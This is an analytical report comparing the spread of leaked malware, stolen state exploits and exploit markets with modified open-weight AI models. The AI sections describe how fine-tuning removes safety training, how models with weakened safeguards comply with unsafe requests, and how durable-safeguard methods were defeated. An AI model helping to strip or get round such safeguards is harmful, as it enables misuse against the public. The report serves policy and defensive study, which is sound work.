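Ransomware gangs don't normally publish their source code, but several gangs' code has leaked. Babuk's leaked in September 2021. The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 'Babuk' imitators* reports that the gang's builder had already leaked in June. A builder is a program that produces customised ransomware from a list of settings, so its user doesn't need to write any code.

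Part of the Babuk code attacked ESXi, VMware software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. Encrypting one such machine can stop much of a company's work, and few ransomware developers knew how to do it. Even so, there was little sign that anyone reused the code until well into 2022. Analysts at the security company SentinelOne compiled the leaked code into a reference program and compared later ransomware with it. SentinelLABS's *Hypervisor Ransomware*, which reports the results, traces ten ransomware families to Babuk and dates their emergence to between mid-2022 and mid-2023.

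The borrowers included Conti, one of the most notorious gangs of the time, whose leaked chats show that it had struggled to get its own ESXi program to work. A version of the program appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Babuk leak, and an earlier prototype closely resembles Babuk. The evidence on REvil, another large gang, is weaker. Its ESXi program was in use by June 2021, before Babuk's source code leaked, so the two gangs may have hired the same developer. SentinelLABS saw no obvious similarity to Babuk in the ESXi programs of four other big gangs, ALPHV, Black Basta, Hive and LockBit, but had given these only "a cursory glance".

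Conti's source code leaked in early 2022. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, told The Record that his team had found more than 150 "new" ransomware groups that year, most of them using code from Conti or REvil.

LockBit's builder leaked in September 2022, allegedly through a disgruntled developer. About a week later, a gang named Bl00dy was using it in attacks (Paganini, 2022, *Bl00dy ransomware gang started using leaked LockBit 3.0 builder in attacks*). Bl00dy had previously used the leaked Babuk and Conti builders, according to Security Affairs. The LockBit builder stayed in use, and Kaspersky's *LeakedLockBitbuilder-based ransomware impersonates employees and self-spreads incident analysis* (2024) describes an attack in Guinea-Bissau in which intruders used it to make ransomware that spread by itself.

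| Release | First documented reuse | Delay | Latest documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai source code, September 2016 | Attack on Dyn, October 2016 | 3 weeks | August 2026, as Moobot |
| Babuk source code for ESXi, September 2021 | Probably Conti's program, April 2022 | 7 months | First half of 2023, when SentinelLABS looked |
| LockBit builder, September 2022 | Attacks by Bl00dy, September 2022 | About 1 week | Early 2025, under the name "Babuk" |

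The delay seems to depend on how much work remains for the person who finds the code. Bl00dy only had to choose settings. Mirai's new operators had to set up servers, but the devices it attacked were plentiful and the password list came with the code. Users of the Babuk source code had to compile and adapt it, then get into a company's network. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and a slow start may also mean that researchers were slow to look. SentinelLABS notes that researchers tend to concentrate on Windows and can miss activity on other systems.

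### What a count of variants measures

A common figure for the number of Mirai variants, 116, comes from *How many Mirai variants are there?* (Liu and Wang, 2018), a conference talk based on 21,108 samples. Liu and Wang got 116 by counting the names that malware authors had written into their versions. When they grouped the same samples by the kinds of attack each could carry out, they got 206. Some malware authors had used one name for very different programs, and the name IZ1H9 alone covered 26 of the 206 variants. Two clusters of samples that looked distinct by another measure had identical sets of attacks.

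Later reports no longer date the number correctly. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* (2026) places the talk in 2023. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) attributes a rise in control servers in late 2025 to Mirai's variants. But that rise was in servers for all kinds of malware, and Mirai and Aisuru together had about 1,400 of the 21,425 that Spamhaus counted in those six months. Smaller Mirai descendants may be missing from the 1,400, but they would have to be very numerous to explain the surge.

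Ransomware counts have the same problem. Recorded Future identified 88 "new" variants in the first four months of 2023, but Liska said that most were recycled code. Rapid7's *Ransomware Radar Report* (2024) counts only 43 new families in all of 2023, down from 95 in 2022. Yet the number of gangs publishing stolen data rose from an average of 24 a month in early 2023 to 40 a month a year later, so more gangs were apparently sharing fewer programs.

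Malware names can also be misleading. In early 2025 a group advertised "Babuk Locker 2.0" and claimed at least 100 victims, many of which other gangs had already claimed. Allender and Sirokova (2025) of Rapid7 obtained the program and found that it was LockBit 3.0 with a new label. Experts also disagree about which programs descend from Babuk. Cisco's research group, Talos, includes ESXiArgs, which hit more than 3,800 organisations in February 2023. SentinelLABS compared ESXiArgs with Babuk and found little in common except a freely available encryption routine.

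So a leak can produce hundreds of named variants without producing hundreds of new threats. The number of named variants matters less to a defender than the number of separate operators and the number of variants that existing defences miss. Shared code can reduce the number missed. Talos points out that defenders can study a leaked program and write detection rules that catch many of its descendants at once.

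### Who uses leaked code

Leaks bring in less skilled attackers. Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* examined 396 samples of LockBit 3.0. Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors* reports that the leaked builder produced 312 of them. Most had settings at or near the defaults, and Kaspersky suggests that their makers were in a hurry or lazy. The ransom notes in 77 of the 396 samples didn't mention LockBit, so people outside the gang probably made those samples.

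In 2023, Talos examined ransomware groups that used leaked code or builders and found that they demanded between $3.50 and $4,390. Established gangs typically asked for millions. Talos suggested that the low demands may have come from beginners, or from people working alone and testing what they had made.

Sellers and hobbyists make it even easier to set up a botnet. *Tracking the IoT Botnet's Bloodline* (Jeon, Kim and Lim, 2025) describes online communities that offer botnet code along with build scripts, instructions for setting up a control server and lists of vulnerable devices. The paper focuses on Rebirth Reborn, a botnet program descended from Gafgyt, an older relative of Mirai. Its apparent author reportedly sold all the source code and left the business around 2022. The program reappeared in late 2024 and infected more than a million devices. It had fewer functions than its ancestors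 and could no longer spread by itself. Jeon and colleagues think this may have been deliberate, but they also consider that the new developer may have lacked the skill to do more.

### Modified versions of open-weight models

Open-weight models have far more derivatives than any malware. When Alibaba announced its Qwen3 models in April 2025, it counted more than 100,000 derivatives of the Qwen family on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on the site and found that licences tended to become more permissive from one generation to the next, often in breach of the original terms.

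These totals overstate variety, as Mirai's do. QuantTrio's compressed copy of Kimi K3 counts as a derivative, although its makers only wanted the model to fit on a smaller server. Several people may upload compressed copies of the same fine-tuned model, and each copy adds to the count.

Models with weakened safeguards make up a small share of released models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, identified 8,608 repositories of them, about half a percent of the models that Laufer and colleagues mapped, though this percentage is rough because the two studies used different methods. Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the modified models with unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and crime. The modified models complied with 80% of the requests on average, compared with about 19% for unmodified models. Small models were sometimes as compliant as much larger ones.

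The test measured whether the models answered, and an answer can still be useless. But it confirms that the models' labels are mostly accurate, unlike the label "Babuk Locker 2.0". The top 5% of uploaders accounted for more than 60% of downloads, so most people who want such a model use one that somebody else has modified.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Developers usually make a model safer after its main training by training it further to refuse certain requests. This changes its answers but leaves most of its knowledge in the weights, and more training can change the answers back. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues reversed the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

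Some researchers have since tried to train models so that later harmful training fails. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two prominent methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that minor changes to the original tests could defeat them. People who download the weights can try as many attacks as they like, including ones the safeguard's developers did not think to test.

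Filtering the training data has worked better. If a model never reads about a dangerous subject, an attacker has no hidden knowledge to bring back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing documents on topics related to biological weapons from the training data of some. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about those topics. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas earlier safeguards had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

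Filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, a weakness that fine-tuning tests do not reveal. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore regain some of what the filter had removed. The models were also tiny by current standards, with about 1/400 as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A larger model might infer missing facts from related ones.

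Filtering training data is also unlikely to work for cyberattacks. A developer can leave out specialist papers on dangerous biological viruses and still have a good general model. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing or repairing the program, and developers want their models to be good at programming. A filter strict enough to keep a model from finding flaws would probably make it worse at programming.

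Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the model's refusals and tried to find out how dangerous it could then become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. This kind of test is useful only before release. It shows the developer which capabilities people would gain if the safeguards failed, but it doesn't make the safeguards last longer.

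### Which is easier to modify

To change leaked source code, a person has to understand it well enough to edit and compile it. A builder removes that requirement, but the user still needs a target. Someone using a descendant of Mirai needs a supply of badly protected devices, and someone using ransomware needs a way into a network.

Fine-tuning takes examples and hardware. The hardware is a serious obstacle for the largest models, since a server that can barely run Kimi K3 in compressed form cannot train the full version. Fine-tuning a small model already cost only a few hundred dollars in 2023. Removing refusals is therefore easier than developing a new variant from malware source code, and once somebody has uploaded the finished model, using it is about as easy as using a malware builder.

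Giving a model knowledge it lacks is much harder, as the filtering experiment showed. Malware developers likewise find it easier to modify existing code than to write a new program. Most of LockBit's imitators changed only the ransom note and a few settings, while Conti had trouble writing its own ESXi program even with paid developers.

Causing harm takes more work with a modified model than with leaked ransomware. Ransomware encrypts files as soon as an intruder runs it on a victim's machine, whereas the user of a model without refusals still has to turn its text and code into an attack on a real target. The amount of extra work is shrinking as models improve. GLM-5.3 can already turn published security fixes into working Firefox exploits, and such an exploit is a large part of what the buyer of a leaked ransomware builder still has to find.

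## Stolen state exploits and the effect of patches

Unlike the source code of Mirai or Babuk, a leaked exploit loses its value as people install the patch for it. In 2017, Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows a month before a stolen exploit for it appeared online, but many people were too slow to install the patch, and attacks using the exploit did billions of dollars' worth of damage.

### The Shadow Brokers

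On 12 August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers invited bids for hacking tools taken from the Equation Group, a hacking team that researchers believe is part of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Shadow Brokers first published samples, then larger batches over the following months. Nobody has publicly established who they were, or how and when they got the tools. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) dates some of the files to 2013.

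On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released an update for SMB, the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) explains that, without the update, an attacker could run code on a machine by sending it specially crafted messages. The user didn't have to click on anything. Two days later a US government notice, CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), urged users and administrators to install the update. The timing suggests somebody had warned Microsoft about what was coming.

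On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published their last large batch. It included EternalBlue, an exploit for the SMB flaw, and DoublePulsar, a backdoor for installing other malware. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, initially found DoublePulsar on about 100,000 devices, according to its *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*.

On 12 May, ransomware called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to copy itself from one machine to the next. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an inquiry by Britain's public spending watchdog into the effects on the National Health Service (NHS). That evening a security researcher registered a domain name that WannaCry tried to contact before locking a machine, and once the domain answered, WannaCry stopped locking machines. The researcher could do this only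 because its developers had built in the check.

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 had no reported infection, but some shut down their email and other systems as a precaution. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five emergency departments had to send patients elsewhere. The health department did not know how much the attack had cost.

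NotPetya followed on 27 June. Hackers from Russian military intelligence delivered it through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program whose developer they had hacked as early as 14 April, according to CISA's *Petya Ransomware*. NotPetya demanded a ransom, but paying was probably pointless. The ID it created for each victim had no apparent connection to the encryption key for their files, so the attackers may not have been able to unlock them.

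NotPetya cost just three of its victims nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. One of the three was Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group that lost its cardiology, radiology and other critical systems for about a week. The shipping company Maersk estimated its own losses at up to $300 million, Fortune (2018) reported. Former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to WIRED, in an article quoted by Xanni (2018), that a White House assessment put the worldwide total at more than $10 billion. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives $10 billion as the top of the range. Estimates for WannaCry differ more widely. Itkin and Cohen put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, while Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts it at billions.

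Most of the NHS machines that WannaCry infected could have been patched beforehand. They ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and NHS Digital, the service's technology arm, had sent out critical alerts in March and April. But NHS Digital could not force anyone to follow its advice, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Machines running Windows XP were a smaller part of the problem. Microsoft released the patch for XP, Windows 8 and Server 2003 only on 13 May, the day after WannaCry struck, according to US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team.

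NotPetya could also infect machines that had the patch. CERT-EU, the European Union's computer emergency response team, found that it tried EternalBlue first and switched to stolen passwords if that failed. It collected the passwords from machines it had already infected and used ordinary Windows administration tools to log in to others. CISA judged that stolen passwords were usually the more effective method. One unpatched machine could therefore endanger a whole network of patched ones, and NotPetya's $10 billion in damage can't be attributed to EternalBlue alone.

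### Copies that spread without a leak

A Chinese espionage group that Symantec calls Buckeye was using some of the same tools a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec's *Buckeye* dates the earliest known attack with them, on a target in Hong Kong, to 31 March 2016. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The group was installing a version of DoublePulsar that differed from the leaked one and seemed to be newer.

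Buckeye installed DoublePulsar with an exploit tool that combined two Windows flaws. NSA tools also used one of the flaws, but the other was Buckeye's own zero-day. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have captured network traffic during an NSA attack and built its own version from that. The group never used FuzzBunch, the program the NSA's hackers used to manage these tools, which suggests it had only part of the collection.

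Itkin and Cohen, who work for the security company Check Point, found stronger evidence of theft in the case of Jian, an exploit that gives an intruder with limited access to a Windows machine full control of it. Microsoft had attributed Jian to a different Chinese group, APT31. Itkin and Cohen noticed that Jian prepared a long list of details about the machine's version of Windows but used only three of them, which suggested that its code came from a larger set of tools. They searched for other programs containing the same table of settings and found two, both in the Shadow Brokers' leak. One of these, EpMe, exploited the same flaw as Jian.

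APT31 had obtained both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of EpMe's files, and copied the exploit in 2014. The group used it from at least 2015 until the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin found it and reported it to Microsoft.

Microsoft's patches of March 2017 closed both the flaw behind Jian and the flaw that both Buckeye and the NSA exploited. They protected updated machines whether or not anyone knew about the Chinese copies, and the public did not learn about Buckeye's until 2019. By contrast, reducing the number of copies would have required knowing who held them.

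Attackers kept going despite the patches. Someone was still using Buckeye's tool in September 2018, after the group had apparently disappeared. Microsoft fixed the tool's second flaw on 12 March 2019, and Symantec found a version of the tool compiled eleven days after that fix. Presumably there were still enough unpatched machines to make the work worthwhile.

### Coruna changes hands

A more recent state-grade tool passed among at least three parties in a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits in five chains. Each chain gives an attacker control of a phone after someone opens a web page on it. The kit targets versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, released between September 2019 and December 2023.

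| When Google saw Coruna | Who was using it | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of a commercial surveillance company | A few selected people |
| Summer 2025 | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users from one area who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of 2025 | Criminals operating from China | Anyone who visited their fake finance websites on an iPhone |

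Each group used the kit against a broader set of targets than the one before. The criminals' version searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account". At least once, the criminals carelessly deployed a debugging version of the kit, which exposed the exploits and their internal code names to Google.

Coruna may have begun as an American government tool. According to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), two former employees of the American defence contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division had developed at least part of it. Google could not establish how the kit changed hands but suspects a market in second-hand exploits, while Schneier on Security suggests that an insider sold it.

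Apple had patched all the flaws that Coruna exploited by the time Google saw the kit in use, as Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports. The browser exploit that Google captured in February 2025 relied on a flaw that Apple had fixed thirteen months earlier. But enough people still used old versions of iOS for the criminals to attack indiscriminately. The security company iVerify called this the first known mass attack on iPhones, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

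Within weeks of the Coruna report, Google described another iPhone exploit chain that several groups were using. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces its use to customers of a Turkish surveillance company, an unidentified group attacking people in Saudi Arabia, and the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna. DarkSword works on newer versions of iOS, 18.4 to 18.7. In late 2025, Google told Apple about the flaws that DarkSword exploits, and Apple had fixed all six by the time Google published its findings.

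Days later, somebody posted a version of DarkSword on GitHub, CyberScoop reported. That March, iVerify and another security company, Lookout, estimated that between 220 million and 270 million iPhones were running vulnerable versions of iOS, according to Compare the Cloud. 9to5Mac's *DarkSword exploit, which affects outdated versions of iOS, leaks on GitHub* notes that Apple also issued fixes for older iPhones still on iOS 15 and 16. Those fixes could protect far more people than removing the code from GitHub, since at least three groups had DarkSword before it appeared there.

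### How quickly a patch takes effect

A patch changes the software an exploit targets, so it works equally well against the exploit's author, a thief and a stranger who downloaded a copy. How much harm the patch prevents depends on when it comes out and how quickly people install it.

When an exploit leaks before a patch exists, attackers can use it even if the patch comes quickly. In July 2015 somebody published about 400 gigabytes of files from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The files included a zero-day exploit for Flash Player, a browser add-on made by Adobe. Adobe released a fix three days later, but criminals were already using the exploit to infect website visitors. The leaked source code stayed useful for much longer. In 2020 Kaspersky described attacks on diplomats that used malware built from Hacking Team's code for infecting firmware, the software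 that starts a computer.

A patch can also fail when it comes out before the attack, because machines get it gradually. Suppose every exposed machine has the same chance of getting the patch on any given day, and call that rate *k*. The share of machines still exposed *t* days after the patch comes out is then exp(−*kt*), which halves every ln 2 / *k* days.

One measurement is enough to estimate *k*. In 2017 a researcher named Erez released Eternal Blues, a free tool that checks a network for machines vulnerable to EternalBlue. SecurityWeek reported that by 12 July, 120 days after the patch, its users had scanned more than 8 million addresses, and about one host in nine was vulnerable. If every host was vulnerable at the start, exp(−120*k*) = 1/9, so *k* is ln 9 / 120, or about 0.018 per day, and the half-life is about 38 days.

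| Date | Event | Days since patch | Share still exposed, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 | 100% |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | 57% |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry | 59 | 34% |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya | 105 | 15% |
| 13 May 2019 | Two years after WannaCry | 790 | 0.00005% |

These percentages make the damage less surprising, though they are rough because people who choose to scan their networks are not typical. By these figures, fewer than half of the machines were protected when EternalBlue leaked, a month after the patch came out, and a third were still vulnerable when WannaCry spread.

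The last row is badly wrong. Even if a billion machines had been exposed at the start, the formula would leave only about 500 exposed in May 2019. *Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (Dissent, 2019) reports that Shodan's data showed about a million exposed machines that month, and that another count had as many as 1.7 million. Both figures left out machines that were not directly connected to the internet but shared a network with one that was. Five years after the patch, the SANS Internet Storm Center still found thousands of vulnerable systems online, even on a cautious reading of its data.

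These counts can't be joined into a single curve. Shodan had earlier counted only 91,081 vulnerable devices, and the rise to a million probably reflects a difference in method, since machines rarely lose a patch. But all the later counts are far above what the formula predicts.

The formula fails because some machines never get the patch. Their owners may have forgotten about them, or may be unable to restart them or replace the old software they run. If these machines make up a share *r* of the total, the exposed share becomes *r* + (1 − *r*)exp(−*kt*), which levels off at *r* instead of falling to zero. If *r* were 5%, a value chosen only for illustration, the July 2017 measurement would imply a half-life of 30 days for the other machines. A year after the patch, about 5% of all machines would still be exposed, compared with 0.13% under the simple formula. The July measurement is consistent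 with both formulas, so early progress is a poor guide to how many machines will stay exposed for years.

Patching also slows over time, even among machines that will eventually get the patch, because the quickest owners patch first. A few unpatched machines can still expose a whole network. Using the scanner Eternal Blues, one organisation found that only two of its roughly 10,000 hosts were still vulnerable, but NotPetya could have entered through either one and then used stolen passwords to reach the rest.

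### Patches against a model that finds flaws

MS17-010 fixed the SMB flaw that EternalBlue relied on, which made the exploit useless on patched machines. No patch can do the same to Kimi K3.1 Pro, because a model that fails to get in through one flaw can look for another. Patches also have no effect on misuse that doesn't need a software flaw, such as writing fraudulent emails or logging in with stolen passwords, as NotPetya did.

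A patch works equally well whether a person or a model found the flaw. Defenders can also download the same weights and use them to search their own software for flaws. How well patches can contain the harm from open-weight models therefore depends largely on whether defenders can find flaws, fix them and install the updates before attackers find and exploit them.

The decay formula gives some idea of what happens when attackers speed up. Suppose they need *T* days after a patch comes out to work out what it fixed and build an exploit. With the 38-day half-life from 2017, a third of machines are still exposed when the exploit is ready if *T* is 60 days, and 98% are if *T* is one day. The average machine then stays exposed for exp(−*kT*)/*k* days, counting machines already patched as zero. That is 18 days if *T* is 60 days and 54 days if *T* is one day. To get back to 18 days when exploits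 take one day to build, defenders would have to cut the half-life of patching from 38 days to about 13.

Attackers seem to be getting faster. Verizon's 2026 annual study of more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches found that attackers can now compromise systems within hours rather than months, and that AI is playing a growing part in this, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Exploiting flaws has overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in. The Firefox exploits that Ament and colleagues produced with GLM-5.3 show that an open-weight model can contribute to this speedup.

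Models also make old exploits easier to reuse. CyberScoop reported that Lookout saw signs that somebody had used a large language model to customise Coruna and DarkSword. Google suspected that a model had written some of the comments in the code that Coruna's criminal users installed on phones.

Patching has slowed. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's finding that the average time to fully resolve a vulnerability rose from 32 days to 43, while the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than the year before. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of how organisations dealt with flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) concludes from these records that defenders are working harder and still falling behind. Qualys sells tools for managing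 vulnerabilities and so benefits from this message, but the figures fit a simple explanation. If an organisation can install only so many patches a month, each flaw waits longer when more are found.

AI can add to the queue even when everyone involved means well. The Center for Internet Security describes AI-generated bug reports arriving faster than people can check them. It blames the backlog for the closure of schemes that paid outsiders to report flaws, including the one for cURL, a widely used program for transferring data.

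There is also more hopeful evidence that AI can do some of the repair work as well as add to it. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and wrote working patches for 43 of them. However, the organisers chose both the software and the flaws, and a real maintainer still has to check that a patch breaks nothing else.

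Defenders can also search software before they release it. A flaw that a company removes at that stage needs no update, so the decay formula doesn't apply, and attackers never get a patch to study. Attackers can't search the software that early unless they obtain the unreleased code. The backlog of flaws in older software might also be temporary. It built up over decades, and once models have found most of it, new flaws should appear only as fast as people and models write new code.

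That argument depends on how many flaws remain, which nobody knows. Defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview may have found most of the serious vulnerabilities in the software they searched, or only a small fraction. If each stronger model finds flaws that the previous one missed, defenders will have to search the same code again with every release, before attackers have a comparable model.

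Even then, some devices will benefit more than others. Coruna did not work on the latest version of iOS, and Apple can send an update directly to hundreds of millions of phones. But many of the home routers and cameras that Mirai's descendants infect go unpatched, because their manufacturers have stopped issuing updates or their owners don't know that updates exist. When a model finds a new flaw in one of these devices, attackers can use it at once, while the owner can do little except unplug the device.

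## Exploit markets and commercial spyware

A patch can make an exploit useless, so anyone who makes money from an exploit has a reason to keep the flaw secret and to stop others from getting a copy of the code. This containment often lasts for years, and no court or police force has to impose it.

### How the trade works

People who find flaws can report them or sell them. Many software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws so that the company can fix them. Brokers usually pay more, and they resell the exploit to governments and other customers without telling the software's maker. Some finders work for contractors that supply intelligence agencies directly.

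After finding a flaw, developers still have to write an exploit for it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, describes how they first write a rough exploit to prove that the flaw is usable, then extend it to every version of the target. In the study's data, the median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days.

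Spyware firms sell a finished product. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, combines exploits with an implant, which stays on the phone and collects data. A government can use it without employing anyone who could build either part. Some of its exploits are "zero-click", meaning they work without the phone's owner tapping anything.

An exploit is information, so its owner could sell it to any number of buyers. But any buyer who uses it might expose it, and the resulting patch would disable it for all of them. If every holder has the same independent chance of exposing an exploit, it lasts half as long on average with two holders as with one. Buyers therefore pay more for an exploit that nobody else has. They can also give the seller a reason to keep it secret after the sale. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes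 contracts in which the Russian broker Operation Zero promised an initial payment after checking that an exploit worked and further payment if it kept working.

Exploit brokers advertise high prices. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers up to $7 million for a zero-click iPhone exploit that leaves no trace, according to ForkLog, a technology news site. That is about 40% of Google's total bug bounty payments in 2025. Exploits for devices at the edge of a network can cost much less than exploits for the computers and phones behind them, as TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* found in archived prices paid by a defunct Chinese buyer.

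| Buyer and date | Price | Item | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Zero, 2023 | Up to $20 million | Phone exploit chain | Advertised maximum |
| Crowdfense, 2026 | Up to $7 million | Zero-click iPhone exploit | Advertised maximum |
| Crowdfense, 2026 | Up to $5 million | Zero-click Android exploit | Advertised maximum |
| Operation Zero, December 2023 | $2 million | Stolen exploit, target not public | Contract |
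| Google, 2022 | $605,000 | Android chain of five flaws | Record bug bounty |
| Operation Zero, June 2025 | $500,000 | Stolen exploit, target not public | Contract |
| Operation Zero, 2022 | About $240,000 | Stolen exploit, target not public | Contract |

The contract prices are better evidence than the advertised ones because they come from a criminal case. But the seller had stolen the exploits and couldn't easily shop around, so an honest seller might have got more. Advertised maximums can also be too low. SecurityWeek reported that when Operation Zero offered $20 million, its head told TechCrunch that rival brokers probably paid more than the prices on their outdated lists. One research firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times the prices on a well-known broker's list, in a passage quoted in blkstone's *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (2017).

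### How long a flaw stays secret

Even an exploit that never leaks loses its value if someone else finds the same flaw and reports it. To estimate how often this happens, Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 from a private research group they call BUSBY. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. Three analysts searched vulnerability databases and mailing lists for signs that an outsider had made each flaw public.

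On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after BUSBY found it. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed hidden for more than nine and a half years. Only 127 of the exploits had the dates needed for this calculation, and the average could be off by more than a year in either direction.

Ablon and Bogart also calculated how much of a stockpile outsiders would find and disclose in a year. The median across one-year periods was about 5.7%. If that rate stayed constant, outsiders would find and disclose about one third of the stockpile within 6.9 years (1 − 0.943^6.9 ≈ 0.33).

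The estimate of one third is probably too low, because RAND's two main figures imply different constant rates. If flaws become public at a constant rate and last 6.9 years on average, about 13.5% become public each year, and 63% do so within 6.9 years. The 5.7% figure is the median yearly share, and those shares varied widely. A few years with many disclosures would raise the average rate without changing the median, which may explain part of the gap.

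*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public bug reports instead of a private stockpile. The researchers collected 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. At least two separate parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The researchers had published higher rates for Chrome and Firefox a few months earlier, before removing duplicate reports from the same source, including many from Google's automated testing.

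| Estimate | Yearly rate | Share found within 6.9 years if the rate stayed constant |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median year | 5.7% | 33% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 55% |
| Herr and colleagues, all four programs | 12.7% | 61% |
| Ablon and Bogart, implied by average life | 13.5% | 63% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 82% |

For the figures from Herr and colleagues, the last column is only an illustration, because the rate of second reports was far from constant. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of second reports came within a month of the first. The study also misses anyone who found a flaw after its patch came out, since people have little reason to report it by then.

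The studies disagree mainly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that a skilled private group had chosen to use in attacks. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, who may both have been hunting for bounties in the same popular product. Flaws that are easier to find probably attract more duplicates. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier. The exploits in Ablon and Bogart's RAND study also mostly targeted closed-source software, especially Microsoft's, while all the programs in Herr and colleagues' study were open source.

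Neither study could count the flaws that a rival government had found and kept secret, yet an agency deciding whether to keep an exploit needs that information most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's figures. The Shadow Brokers' leak offers a little evidence, since Herr and colleagues report that one of five serious flaws in it had already turned up in someone else's attacks. They warn against reading much into this because nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its collection leaked.

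Both sets of figures also predate AI models that can find flaws. Google Cloud expected AI to help people find flaws and write exploits faster in 2026. Herr and colleagues noted that different people can find the same flaw with the same tool, and that attackers are more likely to use a tool if it is widely available. An open-weight model is such a tool, and thousands of people can run identical copies of it on the same code. Rediscovery has therefore probably become more common since 2017, though it is unclear by how much. If so, exploit stockpiles will lose their value sooner, and governments will have less reason to keep flaws secret.

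### The theft from Trenchant

Keeping an exploit secret also depends on everyone who has access to it. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, was an executive at Trenchant, the hacking division of L3Harris. Trenchant, which may have built part of the Coruna iPhone kit, sells exploits only to the US government and its allies. From 2022 to 2025, Williams stole eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero.

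Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams used his access to that network to copy the code onto a portable drive, then moved it to his own computer and removed anything that identified him or the company. In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. The company had just made Williams general manager and put him in charge of the internal investigation. Trenchant fired another employee, who denies stealing anything. Williams signed his last contract in June 2025, days before meeting the FBI to discuss the theft.

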